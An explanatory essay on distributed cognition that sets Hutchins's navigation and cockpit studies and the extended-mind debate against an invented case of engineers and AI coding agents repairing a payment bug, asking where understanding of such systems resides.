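# Distributed cognition: whether understanding of a complex system resides in people, tools or their combination

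## What it means to ask where understanding resides

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that treats remembering, computing and deciding as processes spread over people, tools and time. It took its present name in the mid-1980s. Its best-known cases come from the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who watched crews at work on the bridge of a US Navy ship and in airliner cockpits. In this view, a crew and its instruments can together remember a number or compute a position that no member remembers or computes alone. Whether the crew and instruments together can also understand what they are doing is a further question, which now arises well outside cockpits.

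In an invented example, six engineers run the payment system of an online shop. AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with tools and little supervision, wrote most of the program. One evening a customer receives the same refund twice, and the log shows two requests to the bank, thirty seconds apart. An engineer asks an agent why, and the agent reads the code and correctly replies that the program repeats any request the bank has not confirmed within thirty seconds. A second engineer, who negotiated the contract, knows that the bank may take up to sixty seconds. A third remembers that the bank can ignore a repeat if each request carries its own number. By midnight the team has added the numbers and fixed the fault. The team could get the answer to every question that came up from some person, record or program, but none of the six engineers could have answered them all.

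Arrangements like this are now common. On GitHub, the biggest site for hosting code, programmers normally propose changes as pull requests, which are reviewed before they join the program. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests there in September 2026, about 110 million of them, up from 17% in March. The figure counts proposals, not lines of code, and covers only the agents GitHub could detect. EconoTimes, in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, reports that AI generated 75% of new code at Google by April, subject to engineers' approval. The share for the whole industry is unknown. Research is moving the same way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic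 says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read what their agents write.

### Four terms

A representation is anything that stands for something else and that people or machines can use in its place. In *The Power of Representation*, Norman describes a driver, Henri, explaining a car crash to friends at a table. One pencil is Henri's car, another is the car it hit, and a paper clip is the dog that ran into the road. A friend picks up the first pencil and shows how Henri might have steered instead. The friends can reason about the crash by moving pencils because the pencils preserve what matters (who was where, and when) and leave out the rest. But the pencils don't have the size or weight of cars, so the friends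 can't use them to work out how far the car would have skidded.

The choice of representation also changes how hard a problem is, and for whom. Norman describes a game in which two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Suppose one player has 8, 4 and 5, and the other has 2 and 3. Most people need a while to see what the second player should take. Now write the digits in a square with the rows 4 9 2, 3 5 7 and 8 1 6. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so this is the same game as noughts and crosses, and people can see at a glance that the second player must take the 6 in the corner. Norman adds that the arithmetical version is easier for a computer. Similarly, in the payment system, a record that an agent can search in a second may be close to useless to a tired engineer, even though it contains all the information.

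Heersmink (2013), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Artifacts*, defines cognitive artefacts as physical objects made by people that contribute to performing a cognitive task. A shopping list is one example. Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, follows the psychologists Michael Cole and Peg Griffin in arguing that such a list does not improve the shopper's memory. The shopper uses the skills of writing and reading instead of recall, and the shopper and list together perform better than the shopper would alone.

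A sociotechnical system consists of people and equipment that do a job together, such as the cooks, stoves and order slips of a restaurant kitchen. The term comes from research in British coal mines. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations, was looking for ways to raise productivity without heavy spending. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, went back to the Yorkshire colliery where he had once worked. According to Trist's *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), he found miners on one seam working in a new way, in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Output was high and absence low. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanisation had split the work into single-task jobs that supervisors had to coordinate. Trist concluded that researchers could no longer study the machinery and the social relations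 separately, because results depended on the fit between them. They needed to study the whole work system, whereas earlier researchers had studied the single job.

That conclusion is about the unit of analysis, the thing whose workings one sets out to explain. Consider a family that keeps its appointments on a calendar on the fridge. The father doesn't remember Thursday's dentist appointment, but the household does, provided somebody looks at the calendar on Thursday morning. Both statements are correct because they concern different units. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) hold that the individual is sometimes the right unit, but is too large or too small for other phenomena. To choose the unit, Hutchins borrows a rule of thumb from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, which is to draw the boundary so that it leaves nothing inexplicable. This usually means drawing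 it where little information crosses. A boundary around any one of the six engineers would fail that test, because most of what explains the repair would lie outside it.

### Asking of a crew what psychologists ask of a person

Cognitive scientists explain what a person does by asking what representations the person has and how those representations change, combine and move. The founding step of distributed cognition was to ask the same questions about people and their tools as a single unit. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins treats two pilots and their instruments this way and argues that the method carries over "with little modification". Hutchins (1995) does the same for a ship's navigation team in *Cognition in the Wild*.

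This approach depends on Hutchins's broad definition of "computation", which covers any case where the state of one representation passes on to another, whatever the two are made of. The bank's sixty-second limit began as a clause in a contract. It became a memory in one engineer's head, then a remark to colleagues, then part of the reason for a new line in the program. Someone explaining the repair can trace the limit through all four stages, using the same terms for what happens inside and outside the engineer's head.

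Studying people and their tools together also has a practical advantage. A psychologist has to infer what a person is thinking from what that person says and does. In a cockpit, as Hutchins points out, many of the representations are on cards and dials or in what the pilots tell each other, so an observer can follow them directly as they change.

Hutchins makes two claims about a cockpit crew and its equipment. The weaker one, about method, is that studying them as one unit explains things that studying each member would not. The stronger one is that the unit has cognitive properties of its own that do not reduce to those of the individual people. A reader can accept the weaker claim and still doubt the stronger, and neither implies that a cockpit has experiences or a mind in the everyday sense.

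Hollan and colleagues present distributed cognition as a way of looking at all cognition, including mental arithmetic in an empty room, and not as a special kind of thinking that occurs only in teams. They even apply it to a single brain, citing Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who described the brain as a society of many small specialised agencies. Researchers still apply it to people and their tools as well. In *Channels and Substrates*, Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026) use it to study analysts who share data across phones, headsets and wall displays. They summarise the ship study as showing that no single member of the crew has all the knowledge the job needs, and the same would be true of the payment team.

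### Across people, between people and things, and through time

Hollan and colleagues name three ways in which a cognitive process can be distributed, and most real work involves all of them at once.

When a process is distributed across the members of a group, what the group can do depends partly on who talks to whom, because that determines where information can travel. Hollan and colleagues call social organisation a form of cognitive architecture, in the sense of computer architecture. If the engineer who knows the contract moves to another building, the team may spend a week looking for a fault it would otherwise find in an evening, even though nobody in it has forgotten anything.

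A process can also run between a person and material things. Hutchins describes a navigator who must find a ship's speed after it has covered 4,000 yards in 7 minutes. The navigator could do the algebra on paper or use a nomogram, a printed chart with three scales, for distance, time and speed. With the nomogram, the navigator lays a straight edge across the two known values and reads off the third, here about 17 knots, without doing any division. This method requires only lining up an edge and reading a scale, which people do well, and it rules out certain slips that are easy to make in algebra.

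Finally, a process can be distributed through time, when the product of earlier work changes the nature of later work. Navigators have a rule that, for runs of exactly three minutes, the speed in knots equals the distance in hundreds of yards, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is close to 2,000 yards. Somebody once had to notice that, but everyone since has only had to remember the rule. Hollan and colleagues see culture in general as a store of such partial solutions, though they note that inherited solutions can blind people to other ways of doing things. An example from the shop is the thirty-second wait, which an agent had settled on as reasonable months before the double refund and which nobody had thought about since.

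### Processing, knowing and understanding

The nomogram helps to distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse: where the processing happens, who knows the result, and who understands it.

The processing in this case happens across the navigator, the straight edge and the chart. If any of them is removed, the process does not produce the speed. Hutchins insists on separating the abilities a person needs to use an artefact from the computation achieved by using it, and blames much confusion in cognitive science on the failure to separate them.

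A person can know the result of a calculation without taking part in it. The navigator knows that the ship is making 17 knots, and so does a captain who only hears the navigator call it out.

Roughly, to understand a result is to see how it depends on its reasons, well enough to explain it and to say what would follow if things were different. Consider a navigator who uses a nomogram to find a ship's speed. The chart's scales are logarithmic, which turns division into subtraction, and a straight line across suitably spaced scales can carry out the subtraction. The navigator may know none of this and still get the right speed every time. Whoever designed the chart presumably understood it, but that person is not on the ship and may have died long ago.

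Carrying out a process, knowing facts and understanding can be separated in other ways too. A schoolchild who does long division by rote carries out the whole process in their head and on one sheet of paper, and knows the answer, but may have no idea why the method works. An engineer can understand why a bridge stands without knowing how many lorries are on it this morning.

In the shop, the processing that led to the repair ran through several engineers, a log, an agent and a contract. By midnight all six engineers knew what had gone wrong, but it is less clear whether anyone understood it. Suppose the shop changes to a bank that does not check request numbers. Customers might start to receive double refunds again, but to see this, someone has to connect the thirty-second wait, the new bank's delay and the reason for the numbers, and there may be no single engineer who has all three in mind.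 An agent might well give the right answer if asked directly whether the double refunds could return. Whether that would show understanding, and if so, whose, is debatable.

There are four candidate answers to where understanding of such a system resides. The first is that it resides in individual people. Each engineer understands some part, and if nobody sees how the parts fit together, that understanding is missing. The second is that it resides in the tools, so an agent that can trace the program, explain it and predict the effect of a change understands the program even if no engineer does. The third is that engineers, records and agents understand the system together, much as crew and instruments together find the ship's position. The fourth is that an understanding of the whole does not exist anywhere, even though the shop's payment system works and its people and programs can each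 answer some questions about it.

The answer can differ between parts of a shop's system. One engineer may understand all the refund rules while nobody understands the timing. The answer matters when the team changes. If understanding lies in individuals, the shop loses some of it when the engineer who knows the contract resigns, but none when it replaces one agent with another. If understanding lies in the combination, either change could destroy it, and so could deleting the log.

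## Ship navigation and airline cockpits studied as cognitive systems

Hutchins came to ship navigation almost by chance. In November 1980 he spent most of a week in the engine spaces of a Navy ship, studying what its steam plant operators knew. He went up to the bridge for the last few hours, partly to get some air, and became interested in the navigators there. When he began a proper study in 1984, he meant to describe how individual navigators think at work. He realised only after his first period at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over the team.

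### Fixing a ship's position

On the open sea, one sailor can usually do all the navigation. Near land, according to Seifert and Hutchins in *Learning from Error*, the work may be too much for any one person, so a team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port. The ship in *Cognition in the Wild* was an amphibious helicopter transport that Hutchins calls the USS *Palau*, an invented name. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a team of up to ten guided it through San Diego harbour. The team's main product was the "fix", a point on the chart showing where the ship was, and it usually made one every three minutes.

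Each round begins when a team member announces over the intercom that it is time to take bearings. A bearing is the direction of an object, measured in degrees clockwise from north, so due east is 090°. Two sailors, the bearing takers, stand outside on either side of the bridge. Between them they find three landmarks that the team chose beforehand, such as a tower or the end of a pier. They look at each landmark through a telescopic sight, which also shows part of a compass scale, and read off its three-digit bearing.

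The bearing taker speaks the digits into the intercom. Inside, a recorder writes them in a log and repeats them aloud for the plotter, who works at the chart. The plotter sets the number on a hoey, a protractor with a long movable arm, lines it up with the landmark's symbol and draws a line. The ship must be on that line, because the landmark would appear in that direction only from there. A line from a second landmark crosses the first and gives a position. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth, which the team can compare with the charted depth at that position.

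Two bearing lines are enough to fix a position, but the team always draws a third. The three lines rarely meet exactly and usually enclose a small triangle. If one of the bearings is wrong, the triangle grows, so the plotter notices the mistake while plotting. For a landmark two nautical miles away, a one-degree error shifts the line by about 70 yards, and a misheard digit that puts the bearing out by ten degrees shifts it by about 700.

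The plotter uses the ship's course and speed to work out where it should be, starting from the new fix, when the team takes the next one. By the navigators' three-minute rule, a ship making ten knots covers 1,000 yards in three minutes. The predicted position helps the team choose landmarks for the next round. It is also a check, because a fix far from the prediction means somebody has made a mistake or the ship is not moving as the team supposed.

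Most of the posts require little knowledge of the others:

| Post | What the person must know | What the person need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing taker | What the landmarks look like, how to read the sight, when to speak | How to find the ship's position on the chart |
| Recorder | The timing and order of the reports, how to keep the log | What the landmarks look like from the deck |
| Depth reader | How to work the depth instrument | Anything about bearings |
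| Plotter | How to turn a number into a line, and three lines into a position | How the view looks from either side of the ship |
| Navigator | How the whole procedure fits together | Each reading at the moment someone takes it |

A bearing can mean different things to people at different posts. Seifert and Hutchins point out that to the bearing taker, 257 may be only three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn it back into a direction in the world. The navigator understands the whole procedure from long training, but still works mainly from the chart and the log. Keller and Bazerman note that at any moment, no one person is aware of everything going on.

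The system also extends beyond the ship. The sociologist Bruno Latour, writing in the same symposium, criticised Hutchins for describing the team as matching a chart directly to the world. Chartmakers placed some of the landmarks around San Diego for navigators to use. The chart matches the coast partly because of this earlier work ashore, and a full account of how the *Palau* finds its position would have to include it.

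Other navigators do the same job with far less equipment. Hutchins compares the Navy's method with the traditional navigation of Micronesia, in the western Pacific, whose practitioners judge their progress by watching how islands line up against the rising and setting points of stars. When no island is in sight, they imagine one. Hutchins uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of a system: what it computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical things that carry them out. He argues that both traditions compute the same thing but use different representations and physical means. So the task does not determine how much of the thinking happens outside people's heads. The method also depends on staffing. *The American Practical Navigator*, a standard manual, advises civilian navigators, who have fewer people, to cut the military procedure down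 to what is essential for keeping the ship in safe water.

### The loss of the gyrocompass

On one return to San Diego, the *Palau* was moving through the narrow harbour entrance at about ten knots when it lost steam pressure. Steam drove the propeller and supplied the ship's electricity. Without steam, the crew could not reverse the engine, which is how a large ship brakes, and could barely move the rudder. The ship coasted up the channel while sailors below turned the rudder by hand. About twenty-five minutes later, the crew anchored in safe water just outside the channel.

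Meanwhile, the navigation team had to keep producing fixes, but the failure had also disabled its gyrocompass. The bearing takers' sights depended on this instrument, which uses an electrically driven spinning wheel to point to true north. *Navigational Duties*, a Navy training text, explains that a gyrocompass is useless without power, while a magnetic compass still works because it relies only on the Earth's magnetism.

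The bearing takers could still measure angles, but only from the ship's bow. The plotter needed angles from true north. For every landmark, somebody now had to do this sum:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

The relative bearing is the angle clockwise from the bow to the landmark. The compass heading is the direction of the bow according to the magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism and changes with the heading, so someone must look it up again after a turn. Variation corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north. The Naval History and Heritage Command explains that variation changes from place to place and from year to year, and that charts give its value. Both corrections are positive to the east and negative to the west.

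Suppose, with invented figures, that the compass heading is 325°, the deviation is 3° east and the variation is 14° east. A bearing taker reports a tower at 40° from the bow. Then 40 + 325 + 3 + 14 = 382, and subtracting a full circle of 360 gives a true bearing of 022°. Two more landmarks, at 98° and 275° from the bow, have true bearings of 080° and 257°.

A fix done this way takes nine additions, three for each landmark. But the last three terms are the same for all three landmarks as long as the ship holds its heading. Someone who adds those terms first gets 342 and then needs only one more addition per landmark, for a total of five. This also makes the work easier to share, because one person can prepare the 342 while the bearing takers are still finding their landmarks.

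Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes how the team went through "a rather chaotic search" among ways of doing the calculation and ways of sharing it out, then settled into a stable arrangement that in retrospect looked like the work of a good designer. Some of the arrangement came from conscious reflection, but Hutchins found that the division of the mental work arose without it, as each person adapted to what their immediate task seemed to require.

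A simplified, invented example shows how this can happen. The recorder is adding all four numbers for every landmark and falling behind. The plotter, who has nothing to draw yet, adds up the heading and the two corrections and calls out the total. The recorder finds it quicker to add each relative bearing to that total than to start again. The next round goes faster, so they both do the same thing again. The team has now switched to the five-addition method, although both of them were only trying to save time.

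Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did. Close observation of the team can support this claim if "discovered" means that the team came to use a better arrangement, but it cannot show that the team as a whole grasped why the arrangement was better. Hutchins allows that the participants may have come to represent the solution in their own minds after it was working. On that account, they understood the method only after they were using it, if at all. The evidence is a single incident on one ship, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

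### How sailors learn to catch one another's errors

The navigation teams made many mistakes even when nothing had broken down. Seifert and Hutchins watched teams at work on several ships and made sound or video recordings on three. All the teams did their job satisfactorily, but close examination revealed "surprisingly high rates of error". The teams caught and corrected virtually all of these errors themselves, so the number of errors was not apparent from the finished positions.

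To catch an error, a person has to be able to see or hear it or some trace of it, be paying attention, and have some idea of what the correct result would look like. On a ship's bridge, sailors' careers supply much of that knowledge. Novices start by gathering readings and later move on to recording and plotting them, the same path the information follows. A plotter who sees a doubtful bearing has therefore usually taken bearings before and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins remark that navigation teams do not have to work like this and that nobody seems to have planned it. Team members' knowledge would overlap less if novices no longer did the simple jobs, as could happen where AI agents take them over.

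Overlapping knowledge also protects the team when a member fails. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation* summarises an earlier chapter in which Hutchins observed that the real division of labour looked very little like the official one, because people often helped with each other's tasks.

One mistake that Seifert and Hutchins recorded shows how a senior can use this knowledge to catch an error. At noon, with the ship due west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of these lengths from the harbour entrance, which put the mark far out to sea. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected that the ship could not go that far west and be back in time.

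The question was when the ship should turn round to be home in four hours. The novice had instead worked out how far away it could be and still get home in that time if it started back at once. If the ship is already one hour's run from the harbour and goes on for x hours, it needs x + 1 hours to return, so x + x + 1 = 4, and it should turn after an hour and a half. The novice had the right tools and knew how to use them. The senior could see which familiar problem the novice had solved by mistake, and so could explain what was missing as well as reject the answer.

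Corrections were not always so helpful. Sometimes the person who spotted an error was too busy with their own job to do more than complain or tell the other person to do better. Heavy workloads can make this worse, because people under stress make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for other people's.

Seifert and Hutchins also found errors that could have been caught earlier. Bearing takers often behaved as "meter readers", passing on a number without asking whether it made sense as a direction. A sailor looking at a tower to the north-east might therefore report a bearing that points south-west. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing the full circle of directions at each sight, instead of the small part that the sailors could see. The risk is that people who know roughly what number to expect may read that number instead of the one shown. Similarly, a bridge where everyone can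 overhear everyone else makes errors easier to catch but is also more distracting. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to measure these trade-offs.

### When early agreement spreads an error

Hutchins used computer simulations of groups to test whether a team should communicate as much as possible, as the way sailors catch mistakes by watching and listening to one another might suggest. Each member was a small connectionist network, a set of linked units that can be more or less active. Each unit stood for one possible belief about a situation. Beliefs that fitted together strengthened each other and conflicting beliefs weakened each other, so the network gradually settled on one consistent interpretation. It then tended to keep that interpretation even when new evidence went against it. Networks communicated when a unit in one raised or lowered the activity of the matching unit in another.

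When the networks influenced each other strongly from the start, they quickly converged on the same interpretation. That interpretation depended heavily on which way they happened to lean at first, and it could be wrong. Networks that had time to form their own interpretations before communicating kept a wider variety of them. Hutchins concluded that more communication is not always better.

Four officers might see the faint lights of another ship at night, and three of them might think it is sailing away when it is coming towards them. If they all share their impressions immediately, the fourth may give in, and each of the other three may treat the agreement as additional evidence. When the lights become clearer, all four already have an explanation for them. If the officers watch separately for a minute first, some may change their minds, and a disagreement will give them a reason to look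 again. If they never talk, the one who sees best cannot help the others.

The position fix keeps some judgements separate in this way. Each bearing is of a different landmark, so a bearing taker cannot simply repeat the number a colleague has just called out. The three bearings are combined only on the chart, which is why a large triangle is a useful warning of error.

The simulations show that a group can go wrong because of when and how strongly its members influence one another, even if each would have done reasonably well alone. They do not show how often this happens on real ships, and the networks were much simpler than sailors, who can ask each other for reasons and decide whom to trust.

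### How a cockpit remembers its landing speeds

A wing that suits fast flight cannot hold an airliner up at landing speed, so as the aircraft slows, the pilots extend slats from the front of the wing and flaps from the back, in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed. Well below it the wing stalls, meaning it no longer produces enough lift and the aircraft drops. The pilots can't extend everything early, because fast-moving air puts a heavy load on the flaps and slats. They have to make each change at about the right speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

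Hutchins works through an example with the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies while the other handles the radio, the checklists and most of the preparation. Between 25 and 30 minutes before landing, while there is still time to spare, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a display that the aircraft keeps up to date. In the example it is 121,600 lb. This pilot then takes a booklet of cards, usually with one for every 2,000 lb, opens it at 122,000 lb and places it where both pilots can see it. The card gives these speeds:

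| Wing setting | Speed in knots | Marker on the dial |
|---|---|---|
| Slats and flaps in | 227 minimum | Yes |
| Slats out, flaps in | 177 minimum | Yes |
| Flaps at 11° | 155 minimum | No |
| Flaps at 15° | 152 minimum | Yes |
| Flaps at 28° | 142 minimum | No |
| Flaps at 40° | 137 minimum | No |
| Landing with flaps at 28° | 132 | No |
| Landing with flaps at 40° | 128 | Yes |

The pilot who is not flying reads the speeds aloud, and the other repeats them. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with four small pointers on its rim, called speed bugs, and slides them to 227, 177, 152 and 128.

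The pilots use the markers ten or fifteen minutes later, when the aircraft begins to slow down. As the needle approaches 227, the flying pilot calls for the slats, and the other pilot moves a handle to the matching label. The flying pilot calls for the first flaps as the needle approaches 177, and for the larger settings used in landing near 152. The pilots see the dial as divided into regions, each matched to a position of the slats and flaps, with speeds below 128 being dangerous. Because one pilot calls for each change and the other makes it, the second pilot can check that the speed is right before moving the handle. Hutchins thinks the airlines probably divided the job this way so that the flying pilot could keep both hands on the controls, and that the extra check was a side effect.

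All this is a memory in Hutchins's sense, because the crew creates a representation, keeps it and later uses it to guide their actions. Its parts last for different lengths of time. The booklet stays correct for the aircraft's working life. The open page records the weight the crew selected for this landing, and the markers hold the speeds until the landing is over. The spoken numbers are gone immediately, but they let one pilot hear the speeds while looking at something else.

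Hutchins argues that the markers reduce how much the pilot has to remember but do not improve the pilot's memory, just as a shopping list does not improve the shopper's. He therefore considers it a mistake to call them a memory aid, as people often do. The pilot only has to see whether the needle is close to a marker, instead of remembering that 152 is the speed for a certain change of the wing, reading the current speed from the scale and comparing the two numbers. The pilot must still remember what each marker means, because the dial has no labels for the regions. Hutchins suspects that pilots also remember some of the speeds in the ordinary way, though he had no evidence of how well or for how long.

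Another marker, which pilots call the salmon bug after its orange colour, shows the speed the aircraft should be flying. On the final approach, the pilot who is not flying has to speak up whenever the actual speed is more than five knots from this target. That pilot can check at a glance, without subtracting one number from the other, because the base of the marker is about ten knots wide on that part of the scale. The speed is within the limit whenever the needle points at any part of the base. An engineer who had written the specifications for the equivalent dial in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that they did not state how wide the base should be. The engineers had not planned for anyone to measure with it, and had drawn it wide enough to find easily but narrow enough never to hide more than one large mark on the scale.

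Before landing, the pilots check their markers against each other's and against the card. But if the crew opens the booklet to the wrong page, both pilots will copy the same wrong speeds, and their dials will match. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the weight on the card with the weight display, which is only a few inches above where crews normally put the card. As in the simulations, agreement between people is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same source.

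Hutchins concludes that even a complete theory of individual memory would not explain how the cockpit remembers its speeds, though it would explain why the cockpit needs so many pieces of equipment to do so.

### What the field studies establish

Hutchins's method is ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among people and describes in detail what they do. For the cockpit research, he observed the crew on over 100 flights. He also held a commercial pilot's certificate and had completed airline training courses, and he had navigated racing yachts before studying ships. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, doubts that someone who could not navigate could have described the work on the bridge so deeply.

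The ship study uses recordings of real operations, and the conversations Hutchins reports in the book come directly from them. Hutchins later returned to his videos in *Robust Embodied Navigation*, with the hypothesis that navigation teams cope with disruption partly because of how their members use their bodies.

The cockpit account is further removed from particular events. Hutchins calls it "somewhat stylized" and bases the procedure on an airline's operations manual, because he thought real transcripts would overwhelm readers with technical detail. He adds that almost every crew follows this procedure on almost every flight, and that he never saw one fail to compute and set the speeds. The account is therefore good evidence of how the procedure works when pilots follow it, but much weaker evidence of how often they make mistakes or what they do then. Hutchins's claim that the markers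 leave pilots' memory unchanged comes from analysing the task rather than testing pilots, since he did not compare crews with and without markers.

Some of the details are also out of date, because Navy ships now navigate largely by electronics. The Daily Parker's *Navigating by the stars* (2025) describes a trial in which the crew of the USS *Essex* had to navigate without any electrical navigation equipment, including GPS and the software that calculates a position from the stars. The Navy expects its ships to be ready for the loss of such equipment. A crew today may well get its position from a screen, which changes who needs to know what but does not affect the argument about the *Palau*.

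Within these limits, the studies support the claim that a crew and its equipment can remember and compute as a system. Nobody on the *Palau* fixes the ship's position alone when it enters harbour, and the MD-80's speeds stay available throughout the approach even if both pilots forget them. Hutchins means "memory" and "computation" literally when he describes these processes, while Button and other critics doubt that the cognitive vocabulary adds anything to his descriptions.

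Pilots can use these speeds correctly without understanding them, as the navigator could with the nomogram. If ice forms on the wings of an MD-80, the wings stall at a higher speed, but the card for 122,000 lb still gives 128 knots, and the pilots can set their markers, cross-check them and call out deviations exactly as before. A pilot who knows why the landing speed is 128 knots can see that it no longer leaves the same margin of safety, but one who has only learned to keep the needle on the marker cannot. On a normal day, the cockpit remembers its speeds equally well with either pilot at the controls.

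## Whether tools and teams are parts of a mind or aids to one

The bearing log on the *Palau* can illustrate three claims that people often confuse. The most modest, which nobody disputes, is that the log helps the plotter, who would otherwise have to remember every bearing. A bolder claim, which philosophers call the extended mind, is that the log is literally part of the plotter's memory, just as some of the plotter's brain is. The boldest claim, the group mind, is that the sailors with their sights, log and chart together form another thinker, which remembers and knows things in its own right.

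The two bolder claims, that a mind can extend into tools and that a group can think, are independent. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, points out that several people who each think only in their heads might still together form a larger thinker. One person's mind might also extend into a notebook even if no group has ever thought. Philosophers on both sides of the extended mind debate cite Hutchins's work as its empirical counterpart, although he mostly describes teams.

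### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that the mind can extend beyond the head comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). It starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Imagining a quarter turn takes a player about a second. Turning the shape on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often press it just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the button does. They ask why, if the implant's work is part of the player's thinking, the button's work should be treated differently. Their general rule, known as the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if people would readily call the same process part of thinking when it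 happens inside the head.

This covers only processes, and Clark and Chalmers want to show that beliefs can extend too. Otto, an invented character with Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. The argument then runs as follows:

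1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people are not thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment.
2. What makes the stored address a belief is the role it plays. It is there when she needs it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains where she walks.
3. The address in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. The notebook's being outside Otto's skin is not a relevant difference in itself, because whether the mind stops at the skin is the very point in dispute.
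5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

Most of the dispute is about whether Otto's notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory. Someone could steal the notebook, and Otto can't read it in the shower, but Inga's memory has similar limits, since a surgeon could tamper with her brain and she can't consult her memory while she is asleep.

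Clark and Chalmers do not count every written note as a belief. They think the entries in Otto's notebook clearly qualify because of how he uses it: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether a belief needs the last feature. They also allow that experiences, unlike beliefs, may depend on the brain alone.

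### Connected to a mind or part of it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa think this argument confuses being connected to a process with being part of it. A nerve ending releases a chemical that makes a muscle contract, but the release is not part of the contraction. Similarly, they argue, a notebook can be tightly connected to Otto's thinking without being part of it.

For them, the nature of the thing connected is what matters. They propose that thinking must involve representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. The ink marks "53rd Street" have their meaning only because readers of English share a convention, whereas a thought about a tree, on their view, gets its meaning from natural facts about the thinker and the world. They admit that psychology has no settled theory of what makes a process cognitive.

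In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, yet it belongs to a system that does. The four features describe the sort of connection that makes something a working part of a larger system rather than a thing the system merely uses. Clark never meant that a connection could make the notebook itself think. He adds that even if only certain kinds of thing could be parts of a mind, something would still have to determine whose mind a given part belonged to, and he cannot see what could do that except some kind of connection.

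Clark also disagrees with Adams and Aizawa about whether a mental image can get its meaning from convention. Clark argues that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, and that the overlap stands for shared membership only by convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention explains how people came to have such images, just as the invention of the car explains how people came to imagine cars. In their view, this does not show that the image's meaning depends on convention.

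The nerve example defeats any argument that relies on connection alone, but Clark and Chalmers rely on what the address does for Otto. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether a notebook and a memory do the same job.

### How much embedding explains

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues against the extended view, which counts tools as parts of a mind. He defends the more modest embedded view, on which thinking happens inside the person but depends heavily on the surroundings. Someone looking for a friend in a room with no other living thing in it can glance around for anything that moves, without needing a detailed mental picture of the room and the friend's face. The contents of the room make the task easier, but that is no reason to call them part of the searcher's mind. Rupert holds that if the embedded view explains as much as the extended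 one, researchers should prefer it because it departs less from what they already accept.

He also finds a dilemma over whether extended belief requires a person to have consciously accepted the information in the past. Anyone who can ring directory enquiries has easy access to every listed phone number and will accept whatever the operator says. Without the requirement, Otto would seem to believe thousands of facts about the numbers of people he has never heard of. The requirement avoids this absurd result, but conscious acceptance happens inside Otto's head. The inside of the head would then have a special status, and it would be natural to say that Otto uses the notebook as an aid.

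Rupert's other evidence comes from experiments on memory. Psychologists have asked people to learn a list of married couples, then told them that everyone has divorced and remarried. People learn the new couples more slowly than they learned the old ones, because their memories of the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists down can read from the new one. In another experiment, people had to remember word pairs such as "cow" and "ball". Those who made up their own sentence linking each pair remembered the pairs better than those who read a sentence somebody else had written. Rupert sees no reason why making up the sentence should help someone who can look up the answer in a notebook. Nobody seems to have run the notebook versions of these experiments, but his predictions are hard to doubt.

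These differences matter a great deal to a psychologist who studies how people learn and forget, but less to somebody who only wants to know why Otto walked to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers define belief by its role in explaining actions like this walk, and they argue that it is needlessly complicated to say that Otto believes the address is in his notebook and that the notebook gives 53rd Street. But the longer explanation is useful if, for example, a nurse changes the entry to 51st Street while Otto sleeps. Clark and Chalmers leave open what Otto then believes. On the embedded view, he still believes that the notebook has the right address, and he is now wrong.

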